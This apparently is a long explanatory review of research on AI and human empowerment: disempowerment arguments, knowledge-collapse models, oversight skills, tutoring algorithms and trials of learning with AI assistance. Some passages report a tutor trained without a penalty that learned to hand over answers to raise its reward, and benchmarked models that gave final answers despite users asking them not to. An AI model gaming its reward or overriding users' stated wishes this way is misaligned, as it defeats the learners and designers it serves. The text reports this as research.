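Suppose everyone has exactly 1 bit of power, which is a reliable choice between two outcomes. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person loses that choice, no gain for *k* other people can make up for it, however large, as long as

*k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, this protects the person against the gains of only one other person. With ξ = 3, it protects them against the gains of seven others, and with ξ = 20, against those of more than a million.

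There is a good case for strong protection at this point, because a person with no choices can't refuse, bargain or leave, and other people's gains don't help them. Heitzig and Potham admit that their assumptions may seem extreme, but defend them on the grounds that everyone has some minimal rights. The rule would still let a system restrain a dangerous person if two others would otherwise lose their last choice.

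But the formula protects much more than the last choice. It depends on differences in bits, so if everyone starts with 10 bits, a fall to 9 gets the same protection as a fall from 1 to 0. Someone who can still choose among 512 outcomes, down from 1,024, hasn't lost a minimal right.

A high ξ also gives great weight to small losses. Suppose ξ = 20 and everyone can choose between two outcomes, either of which they are certain to get if they choose it. If one person's chance of getting the outcome they choose drops from 100% to 90%, no gain for 66 others could outweigh that loss. Few people would accept that in a hospital or a town budget. It would be easier to defend a separate minimum, below which nobody may fall, with ordinary trade-offs above it.

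### Why institutions serve people

Adding up individual scores also leaves out the power that people have only as a group. Factory workers can shut down a factory together, though none of them could do it alone. If each worker gets an AI assistant, each can do more alone, and every individual score may rise. But if the factory can also run on AI, a strike no longer stops it, and the workers have lost power that none of their scores measured. Heitzig and Potham's formula doesn't measure what groups can achieve together, though they note that one could.

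In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen to humanity as a whole. They start from two reasons why economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also can't work without human labour and thought, and this dependence may matter more than the steering.

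Consumers account for about 70% of American spending, and they have money to spend mainly because employers need their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have historically had reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces. The spread of harmful beliefs has also been limited, because communities that adopted the worst of them tended to fail, and the beliefs disappeared with them.

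If AI can do the work instead, these reasons weaken together. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less need to please its citizens, and companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence the government. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that don't. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and each does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions won't be enough to prevent it, and that nobody has a convincing plan for doing so.

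They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have little say over how the economy or culture develops. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the pressure may come earlier, from people who work with AI. If teams that defer to their assistants produce more than people working alone, those teams will win the business, even if their work no longer reflects the values of anyone on the team.

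AI assistants can make many people individually more capable without making the public more powerful. An assistant increases what a person can do, but that person's influence over an institution also depends on what the institution needs them for.

### Does one side have to lose?

Some critics accept that AI will gain influence but deny that this must make people worse off. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett pointed out that European aristocrats lost relative power in the industrial revolution without necessarily living worse. On this view, people and AI systems with different goals can both gain from trade.

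The economics behind this is sound, because both sides can gain from trade even when the AI is faster at every task. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or tend 20 gardens in a day, while a person can write one report or tend one garden. In the time it takes to tend one garden, the AI could write five reports and the person could write one. If the AI gives the person three reports in exchange for tending a garden, it comes out two reports ahead, and the person gets three reports instead of one.

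But this only compares trading with not trading, so the gardener could still be worse off than before AI. Three reports may buy very little food once AI writes reports by the million and competes for farmland. Trade also needs a law that stops the stronger side from taking what it wants. Barnett's reply therefore shows that AI gains don't automatically lead to human losses, but it leaves open whether people could protect their share after losing most of their influence.

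The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that anyone would try to take people's power away. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he writes that any lone person is already powerless against a society united against them, but this rarely harms them because others hardly ever unite that way. He adds that American and Chinese AI systems also seem unlikely to conspire. This answers fears of an AI conspiracy well, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a process driven by competition. A lone person today also benefits from laws that exist partly because institutions need people like them.

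Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a more damaging objection. Even if wages vanish, people will still own land, shares and AI companies, and will receive the income from them unless AI systems come to own property themselves. So the more likely result is that a few people hold most of the power. Davidson finds it hard to see how national leaders and heads of AI companies would lose control if truthful AI advisers warned them beforehand.

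That seems right about the people at the top, at least for a while. But ownership depends on a state to enforce it, and formal control can become empty, as it has for the British monarch, in whose name the government still collects taxes. The distinction is little comfort to everyone else, because a family with no savings or bargaining power is in much the same position whether a handful of billionaires or a network of AI-run firms makes the decisions.

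*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Voters who notice what is happening could interrupt that progress, but only while governments still depend on them.

### How good advice can use up shared knowledge

A society can lose collective power even if property is secure and every trade is fair. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which people sensibly follow good AI advice and together destroy the knowledge that made the advice useful.

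In the model, a good decision needs both general and specific knowledge, such as a doctor's knowledge of diseases and of her patient. Working through a hard case gives her both, and what she learns about the disease adds a little to what all doctors know. She makes all the effort, but other people get nearly all the benefit of that addition, so that benefit doesn't affect how hard she works.

When an AI system gives doctors accurate advice about each patient, they have less reason to study. They then study less and add less to general knowledge, while new diseases and treatments make the old knowledge out of date. The next generation of doctors inherits less general knowledge, which makes specific knowledge harder to use and so gives them even less reason to study.

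The stock of general knowledge changes according to

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + C) + D

where X is how precisely the community knows the general facts, C is what the current generation adds and D is how much the world changes. With X = 4, C = 1 and D = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, so X stays at 4. If AI advice halves C, X falls to about 3.7 in the next generation and eventually to 2.9. The model predicts a larger fall, because effort keeps dropping as X does.

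Whether knowledge collapses completely depends on the elasticity of effort, meaning how sharply people cut back when effort pays less. The critical value is 4, at which a 1% fall in the payoff from extra effort cuts effort by about 4%. When very little knowledge, X, is left, maintaining it takes effort proportional to X², while people choose effort proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is 6, halving X cuts the effort needed to a quarter but the effort people make to an eighth, so the remaining knowledge disappears over time.

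Below 4, a community always recovers to some positive level of knowledge, though more accurate AI lowers that level. Above 4, there is a tipping point, and a community that starts with less knowledge than this loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy the community loses all its knowledge no matter how much it started with.

For both ranges, Acemoglu and colleagues show that sufficiently accurate AI makes people worse off in the long run, although modest accuracy can help. Each person gains from taking the advice. The loss comes from the effect on everyone else's knowledge, which no individual has a reason to consider.

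The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. In the model, specific advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge. That may be true of a doctor who has to interpret the advice, but a patient who takes the right pill gets better without knowing any medicine. The basic version also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. In an extension where AI does add to it, general knowledge never falls to zero, but the same forces still reduce it unless AI can fully replace human learning.

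Nobody has yet measured the crucial elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi criticise the model on this point and review the evidence in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026). In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. This fits the model, but the discussions may have moved to private chats and company records. Programmers may also have spent the time they saved on harder problems and shared what they learned.

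The proposed remedies are as contentious as the model. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by MIT's Stone Center, which published the model, describes a ban on AI agents until shared knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically impossible. The plan would also mean deliberately giving today's patients worse advice to protect future ones.

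Better sharing of what people learn has no such drawback, and in the model it always makes people better off. A single worldwide AI system may be a poor way to do it, though. In a related model, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, found that replacing specialised local systems with one global system makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. More modestly, an assistant that fixes a rare fault for one programmer could, with her permission, publish the solution where others can find it. That would add to public knowledge, though it wouldn't teach her to find the next fault herself.

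## The case for growth in what people can do unaided

Some people judge AI by unaided ability, meaning what users can later do without it. By that measure, an assistant that fixes a programmer's bug for her is at best half a success, even if it also publishes the solution.

Laukkonen and colleagues ask the system to finish the task and build the user's skill as well. If growth in unaided ability were the only standard, it could favour a system that answered every request with a reading list. Such a system might teach people more than one that did the work, but most of its users would leave. Laukkonen and colleagues also distinguish a scaffold, which supports someone's growth, from a crutch, which makes them psychologically dependent. One conversation can look the same in either case, so they want studies that follow people over long periods.

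### Why keep abilities that a machine can replace

The most obvious reason is that systems fail. If System A crashes during a storm, the water board needs someone who can open the gates by hand. This is a good reason to keep some skill, but it doesn't require people to become more skilled. Two engineers who can prevent a flood until the system comes back may be enough, even if nobody can manage the more delicate combinations.

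Unaided ability also helps people negotiate. When the board first considers System A, it would gain 12 outcomes by adopting it. A year later it would lose 14 by cancelling, because its own skills have faded, so the supplier can charge more for a product that hasn't improved. With System B, the board would lose nothing by cancelling after a year, so it can refuse a price rise.

Unaided ability protects people from AI suppliers better than it protects them from being replaced. A firm that can still write its own reports can turn down an expensive AI contract, but an employee with the same skill gains little if her employer can buy the reports very cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop needing human work, which could happen even if everyone kept their skills.

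Competence may also be part of a good life. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) draw on self-determination theory, which counts feeling effective and skilled among three basic psychological needs. They suspect that AI tools that simply recommend answers undermine this feeling at work, but note that nobody had yet studied the long-term effect.

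How much unaided ability matters depends on what makes a life go well. Among the theories that Laukkonen and colleagues review, perfectionist theories treat the excellent use of human capacities as central to a good life. On these theories, a life in which machines did everything would be a poor one, however pleasant. Hedonic theories value skill only for the happiness it brings. But a perfectionist needn't want people to be good at everything, so someone who plays the cello well can leave her tax return to a machine.

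### Checking the work requires being able to do it

People who supervise AI have a more specific need for skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as the machine does more, and so are less prepared for the rare failures when they are most needed.

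AI agents also produce plans, actions and reports faster than anyone can read them, and users stop paying close attention when they have to approve one step after another. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Poor oversight could then affect the next system. If developers treat a quick approval as evidence of good work, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make quick approvals even more common. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and haven't shown it in a deployed product, but it follows fairly directly from how developers train on human feedback.

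Bainbridge's irony is also a problem for Laukkonen and colleagues, who would count a user as a success if she could supervise the system expertly, even if she couldn't do the task herself. If people lose their judgement when they stop doing the work, she won't remain an expert supervisor for long. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the overseer still catches them.

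One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as it works. Another objection is that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. These replies justify keeping skilled overseers for now, but they don't show that every user needs to be one. An organisation could employ a few people whose job includes regular practice, much as airlines send pilots to simulators.

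### Training a system to help less

Teachers already know how to help with a task and then step back. In 1976 the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helped small children build a pyramid from wooden blocks, and compared this help to scaffolding. Good tutors give more help when a learner struggles and less as the learner takes over. This gradual reduction in help is called fading.

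System B might withdraw its help gradually over a season. In March it sets the gates and explains why. In April it asks the engineers to predict the right setting before it reveals its own. In May the engineers choose the setting and it comments, and by June it speaks up only if a mistake would cause damage. If the engineers do badly in May, it returns to April's approach.

A designer could write this schedule by hand, but the right pace depends on the learner and the task, so researchers have looked for ways to calculate when to help. In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020), Bragg and Brunskill introduced the term "Learning-Compatible Performance Support" for assistance that also promotes learning or maintains skill. Their algorithm, Stochastic Q Bumpers, compares the estimated future reward of the learner's chosen action with that of the best action. The learner's choice stands unless the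 gap exceeds a threshold, above which the algorithm may step in and is more likely to do so as the gap grows. For example, a student pilot could make a bumpy landing but would rarely crash.

The algorithm needs good estimates of how every action will turn out, and it assumes that people learn in a particular way. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, wanted a method that would work with real people without a model of how they learn. They estimate how useful a situation is for learning as

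learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

If a driver takes a bend equally well with or without help, she has little left to learn there. If she crashes even with help, the bend is too hard for now. The system guides her towards situations in between and gives her more control when she reaches them. If the machine normally supplies 80% of the steering and learnability is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the machine's share falls to 80% × (1 − 0.75), or 20%.

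Srivastava and colleagues tested this on 60 people in a driving simulator. Half of them drove two laps of a race track unaided, then two practice laps, then two more unaided laps. People who practised with the new method improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as those who practised with ordinary shared control. People who practised alone improved even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice as those who used the new method.

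The other half learned to park. The new method's advantage was largest when people had to start from an unfamiliar angle, where the gain was more than seven times that from ordinary shared control. Such ratios overstate the benefit, because people learned so little with ordinary shared control. Each session was only about an hour long, so the study can't show whether people kept the skill.

The formula for learnability measures the gap between assisted and unaided performance, which is also where dependence comes from. The method treats a large gap as a good place to practise, which is often sensible, but a large gap doesn't prove that a person can close it. For example, no amount of practice would let the board's engineers adjust every gate each minute through the night.

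### Rewarding later performance

A more direct approach is to test people without the system and train it on the result. Buçinca and colleagues did this with a program that helped people choose exercises for fictional patients. For each case, the program could give no help, give an explanation without a recommendation, give both, or offer both on request. Its reward was

reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without help

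where λ sets how much learning matters. With λ = 0 the program cares only about today's decision, and with λ = 1 only about the later test. The researchers collected decisions from 142 people who received a random mixture of help, then calculated the best kind of help for each situation.

Two experiments tested the programs, the first on 316 people and the second on another 964. In both, people using programs trained for accuracy made better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. This partly reflects a generous assumption, since the programs had information about when the AI's advice was wrong and could withhold it.

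Programs trained to improve learning were much less successful at improving it. In the first experiment, people learned more from them than from the accuracy programs only if they didn't especially enjoy thinking hard, and the second experiment found no such advantage. People didn't learn significantly more from them in either experiment than from always seeing a recommendation and an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to a weak signal and a lack of reliable ways to teach. The second experiment also gave people only 15 practice cases, down from 21 in the first.

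In the second experiment, people who were less keen on hard thinking learned more when the AI gave explanations without recommendations than when it gave both. But they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong, so help that teaches people about a subject doesn't necessarily teach them when to distrust the helper.

### Tutors that give the answer away

Training a chat-based tutor takes far more conversations than researchers can easily collect from real students, so developers often use a second AI model as the student. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) rewarded a tutor when its simulated student could solve a maths problem after their conversation. The tutor lost a set number of points if an AI judge decided that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly.

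| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate, in percentage points | Conversations in which the tutor gave the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training led the tutor to give away answers. The student was tested on the same problem with the conversation still in view, so the easiest way for the tutor to raise the score was to state the answer. The reward measured what the student could do with help, although its designers cared about whether the student learned.

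Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. Their student attempts a new problem of the same kind and can see only its own side of the conversation. The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

A student who goes from 40% to 55% has gained 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, so the score is 0.25. A tutor can raise the score only by getting the student to write down reusable reasoning.

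This removed the incentive to give away answers, but the tutor went on doing it because it didn't lower the score either. In tests of a small model, a tutor trained on this reward alone gave the solution in 61% of conversations. Adding a rule that penalized false statements and giving away solutions cut this to 31%, and the student's gain was almost the same (0.25 compared with 0.23).

The largest model trained this way asked students to justify their reasoning in 21.8% of its teaching moves, up from 9.0%. Although it was rewarded for students' unaided performance, it stopped giving them any work to do alone. Independent work helps students over many problems, and each training conversation covered only one. A designer who wants a system to step back must therefore reward it over a period long enough for the benefits of doing so to appear.

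Another weakness is that the simulated student never changes. It "learns" only in the sense that its own earlier notes help it answer. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made simulated students more realistic by training them on the records of 60 real learners of chess, English writing and maths. The simulated chess players chose the real player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 in the same role. Human experts also preferred a chess tutor trained with one of these simulated students. But the simulators were built to show whether a student corrects a mistake just after reading the tutor's advice, and a good tutor also needs to know whether the student will avoid that mistake next month.

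### Tools as part of a person's ability

The case for unaided ability may rest on a mistake about what counts as part of a person. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. On this view, testing Otto without his notebook would be like testing Inga after damaging her brain.

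On this view, "unaided ability" is an arbitrary measure. Nobody tests an accountant without spreadsheets or a blind man without his cane. A surgeon can't make a scalpel, mix an anaesthetic or generate the electricity for the lights, but we still say she can operate. Civilisation works because people rely on strangers for almost everything, which leaves them free to become very good at a few things. People who insisted on doing everything themselves would be poor, and most of them would be bad at most of what they did.

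Clark applied this to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He compares fears about AI with Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory, and argues that people have always thought with the help of things outside their heads. Writing probably did weaken memory, but few of us would give it up. Advocates of unaided ability have to explain why AI is different from writing.

Clark and Chalmers's own conditions partly answer this objection. Otto always has his notebook with him, trusts it automatically, and accepted its contents when he wrote them down. A rented AI system may change overnight or disappear when a bill goes unpaid, and it gives answers that its user has never considered. Engineering can remove some of this difference, since a model that runs on a person's own computer can be as permanent as a notebook. The objection therefore succeeds against the idea that people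 should hold every ability unaided, and advocates need to say which abilities people should still hold that way.

### Which abilities people should hold themselves

Each reason for wanting unaided ability allows different exceptions. Protection against failure requires only the skills that people would have to use before other help could arrive. The board should be able to open the gates in a storm, but it can wait a week for a seasonal forecast. Not everyone needs such skills if a few trained people have them, as lifeguards do on a beach.

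To oversee AI, people must be able to tell good work from bad where there is no other way to check it. AI now does almost every kind of office work, so people could end up having to keep almost every office skill unless the requirement is limited to work where errors are hidden and serious, such as judging whether a dam is under strain. Skills can lapse where results are easy to check, as with formal proofs. Engineers may also need to practise some dull parts of the job, because that is how they learn what a healthy dam looks like.

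People need a real alternative in order to bargain, and another supplier is often enough. But they can't hand over the ability to decide what they want, understand roughly what they are giving up, and refuse. Someone who needs an AI adviser to decide whether to keep her AI adviser is in a weak position, even if many other advisers are available. Every adult needs this ability, though only a few need to know how to run a dam.

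The argument from a good life gives no general list of skills worth having, because people value different ones. But it does imply that people need to have these skills themselves. For someone who values being able to play the cello, it isn't enough that a few trained people still can.

This reply withstands the objection, but it supports a much smaller claim than the original. Growth in unaided ability is optional for most tasks, but important for a limited set of emergency, checking and decision-making skills, and for whatever else a person wants to be good at.

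### Reliance that people would endorse

If people differ about which skills they value, a system could let them decide. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as that of someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest.

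Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish guidance that people have consented to from goals imposed on them. Some users may want a system that simply follows instructions, while others may choose one that holds them to their long-term plans. This approach works quite well for the student at midnight. If she told the system in September that she wanted to learn to write, it has a reason to offer an outline instead of an essay, and she can still change her mind.

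Reliance can distort endorsement just as it distorts goal inference, since engineers who have lost their skills may sincerely approve of System A. Their approval would mean more if somebody had told them how much skill they were likely to lose and asked them at the start, when they could still run the gates. A system could ask again from time to time, while they can still work without it.

Asking whether people endorse their own reliance on AI also misses losses that fall on others. If every doctor in a hospital lets AI read the scans, there may be nobody left who can notice its mistakes. Personal endorsement is a good test for skills that matter mainly to the person who has them, but an institution has to decide which checking and emergency skills its staff must keep.

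Institutions can also set rules for learners. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in 2024, gives an example in which a developer tells the model to act as a patient algebra tutor and never to give away the full answer at once. When a student asks it to ignore those instructions, the model should keep tutoring. The developer has decided that the student should learn, which is easier to defend in a school than in a general-purpose assistant for adults.

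### What models do when people ask to learn

Written principles don't guarantee that models follow them. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support people's control over their own lives. To test one of these, encouraging learning, they used 500 simulated requests in which a user asked for help with a problem, usually from a course, and asked the model not to state the answer. An AI judge started each reply at ten points and took off seven if the reply contained the final answer or a complete solution.

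The average score was 33.5%. Claude 4.1 Opus did best with 62.0%, and GPT-5, the best of OpenAI's models, scored 42.9%. A typical reply explained the method step by step and then gave the answer. All these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The AI judges also agreed less about learning than about some other behaviours, such as leaving important decisions to the user.

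Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to train models to raise these scores, and they accept that some users may prefer an assistant that scores badly. That is a fair point about busy adults who want a quick answer, but it doesn't justify the low scores here. These users had asked for guidance without the answer, so a model that followed their instructions would have avoided the largest penalty.

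## What people can do once the assistance is removed

A model that gives users the answer may do no harm if they learn just as much as they would have without it. To test this, researchers let one group work with AI and another work without it, then take the AI away and give both groups the same test. Most of these trials measure how much skill people gain, so a bad result means that the AI users learned less than they would have alone. Very few measure whether people lose skills they already have, which is the danger for the water board's engineers.

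The tests differ from trial to trial, so researchers often report results in standard deviations, using a measure called Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (AI group's average score − other group's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.2 puts the average AI user at the 42nd percentile of the other group, and a *d* of −0.74 puts them at the 23rd.

### Trials in which AI users did worse alone

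*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with about 1,000 high-school maths students in Turkey. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that they took alone.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter experiments with 1,222 American adults. Two used fractions and the third used reading comprehension. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to work on alone. People could skip a problem without penalty, so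 the skip rate was a rough measure of persistence.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group, control group | Skipped: AI group, control group | *d* for problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% | −0.45 |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% | −0.20 |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more weak students stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this problem by testing everyone before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in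 skipping was then small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the remaining gap may reflect effort more than skill, since people are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to feel that working alone is unusually slow. Participants may also have tried less hard because they earned the same however many problems they solved.

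In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new at work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower (*d* = −0.74).

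Surprisingly, the AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although all 26 of its members finished both tasks and 4 of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time. Some members of the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. The largest gap in the quiz was in finding errors in code, perhaps because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

### Trials in which AI users did better alone

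Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Each student had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the control group answered 56.3% of questions correctly and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher (*d* = 0.28). A week later the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead (*d* = 0.21), and it also wrote somewhat better essays without AI.

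These gains are less certain than they look. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later, but a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the AI had no effect. Still, nothing in this trial suggests that ordinary ChatGPT made students learn less on average.

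AI has also produced good results when people did the work and it gave them feedback. In a trial that Fan describes, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 adults practise empathetic communication while AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports that students who practised with an AI tool called Vantage scored 67.6% on a business plan, compared with 60.5% for the control group (*d* = 0.62). The control group had only 16 students, and a business plan is weaker evidence of unaided skill than a supervised test.

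Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, reviews evidence from outside schools. Call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before it arrived. Chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, mostly at the lower levels. A chess computer acts as the opponent, so the player still has to think of the moves. Yao also notes that, in the trial with patent lawyers, juniors who had used AI were more likely than other juniors to score either well or badly without it. They showed no average gain, perhaps because some learned faster while others relied on the tool instead of learning.

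Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The true average is probably lower. Some of the studies tested purpose-built tutors instead of ordinary chatbots. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants, and an analysis of maths teaching that found signs of disappointing results going unpublished. Even so, it would be wrong to say that AI help generally lowers unaided ability.

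The results may differ partly because participants had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and paid them according to their performance. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. The trials also differed in subject, participants and tests, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, the same chatbot could help a student when she is curious and harm her when she is rushing to meet a deadline.

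### Answers, hints and thinking aloud

Bastani and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that design matters, because they also tested a version of the chatbot that used the same GPT-4 model but gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solutions. Students with this version did 127% better on practice problems than students without AI, and Fan reports no statistically detectable loss in the exam. They therefore did better than students with the ordinary chatbot in practice as well as in the exam. But the exam result doesn't rule out a loss, and it isn't a gain.

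Withholding too much help can also fail. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, which Fan also describes, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of AI feedback. Students revised their work 12.1% of the time when they received only reflective questions, and 27.5% of the time when they also received direct advice. Beginners often couldn't tell from a reflective question what to do. The trial doesn't show which group could later do more alone, but students who ignore feedback are unlikely to learn much from it.

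Most other evidence on this point comes from people who chose how to use the AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI, solved 89%. These groups had done about equally well at the start, but people who ask for hints may be more interested in the task.

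Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their AI users and sorted them into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check or fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
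| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups in the first and last rows both let the AI write the code, but one stopped there and the other spent a few more minutes finding out how it worked. If the difference in their results is real, an assistant could finish the task first and teach afterwards. But only two people took the extra time, which is far too few to establish this, and they may have been more curious than the other programmers.

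Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to influence whether people asked for help by varying how many points they lost per request. They gave 124 adults logic puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone at the start and again at the end. For the 20 minutes in between, one group had no AI, while two others could give up a fraction of a point to learn the position of a randomly chosen object. People who lost 0.1 points per request asked for help about twice as often as those who lost 0.18.

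All three groups improved, and in the final round they were equally accurate. But people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had worked without AI. On a measure combining speed and accuracy, they improved about a third less than the group without AI, although the evidence for this difference is weak. The help only revealed part of the answer, so neither price nor explanation made it instructive.

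Wu and colleagues then looked at what share of their time on each puzzle people spent working alone before asking for help. More time alone went with larger gains in skill, whereas the number of requests made no difference. An extra minute alone, out of the 20, went with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final round. This suggests that assistants should let people try first, but participants chose when to ask, so those who waited longer may have differed in other ways.

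In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had 111 people finish a game of Othello with a GPT-5.5 coach that revealed the best move on request. These people then played two similar endgames alone, and another 100 people played all three without AI. Players averaged 27.3 discs with the coach and 21.5 without it, but the two groups did about equally well in the later endgames, which is a problem for judging AI by assisted work.

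Within the coached group, players who did better with help tended to do worse alone (the correlation was −0.31, where −1 would mean a complete reversal of the order). Players who often asked for the next move got more discs with the coach and fewer without it. Players who often explained their own thinking did better alone, and those who did so in at least 40% of their messages beat the group without AI by 1.8 discs a game.

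Assisted results can be misleading, as two players show. One asked the coach "where?!" and then "now?" four times, and won the assisted game in just over a minute, but averaged only 24 discs alone. The other asked about general principles and lost the assisted game badly, with 19 discs. Although this player complained that the coach hadn't been helpful, they then averaged 36 discs alone, which tied for the highest score in the study.

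Players who thought aloud may have been people who would have learned anyway. Li and colleagues found that differences in initial skill didn't explain the result, but their measures of skill were weak. They also rewrote some of the players' messages and sent them to the coach again. Asking directly for a move made the coach more likely to give one, while asking about a past move made it more likely to explain the board. So the way users ask partly determines the kind of help they get, even when the assistant's instructions stay the same.

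### Years of ordinary use

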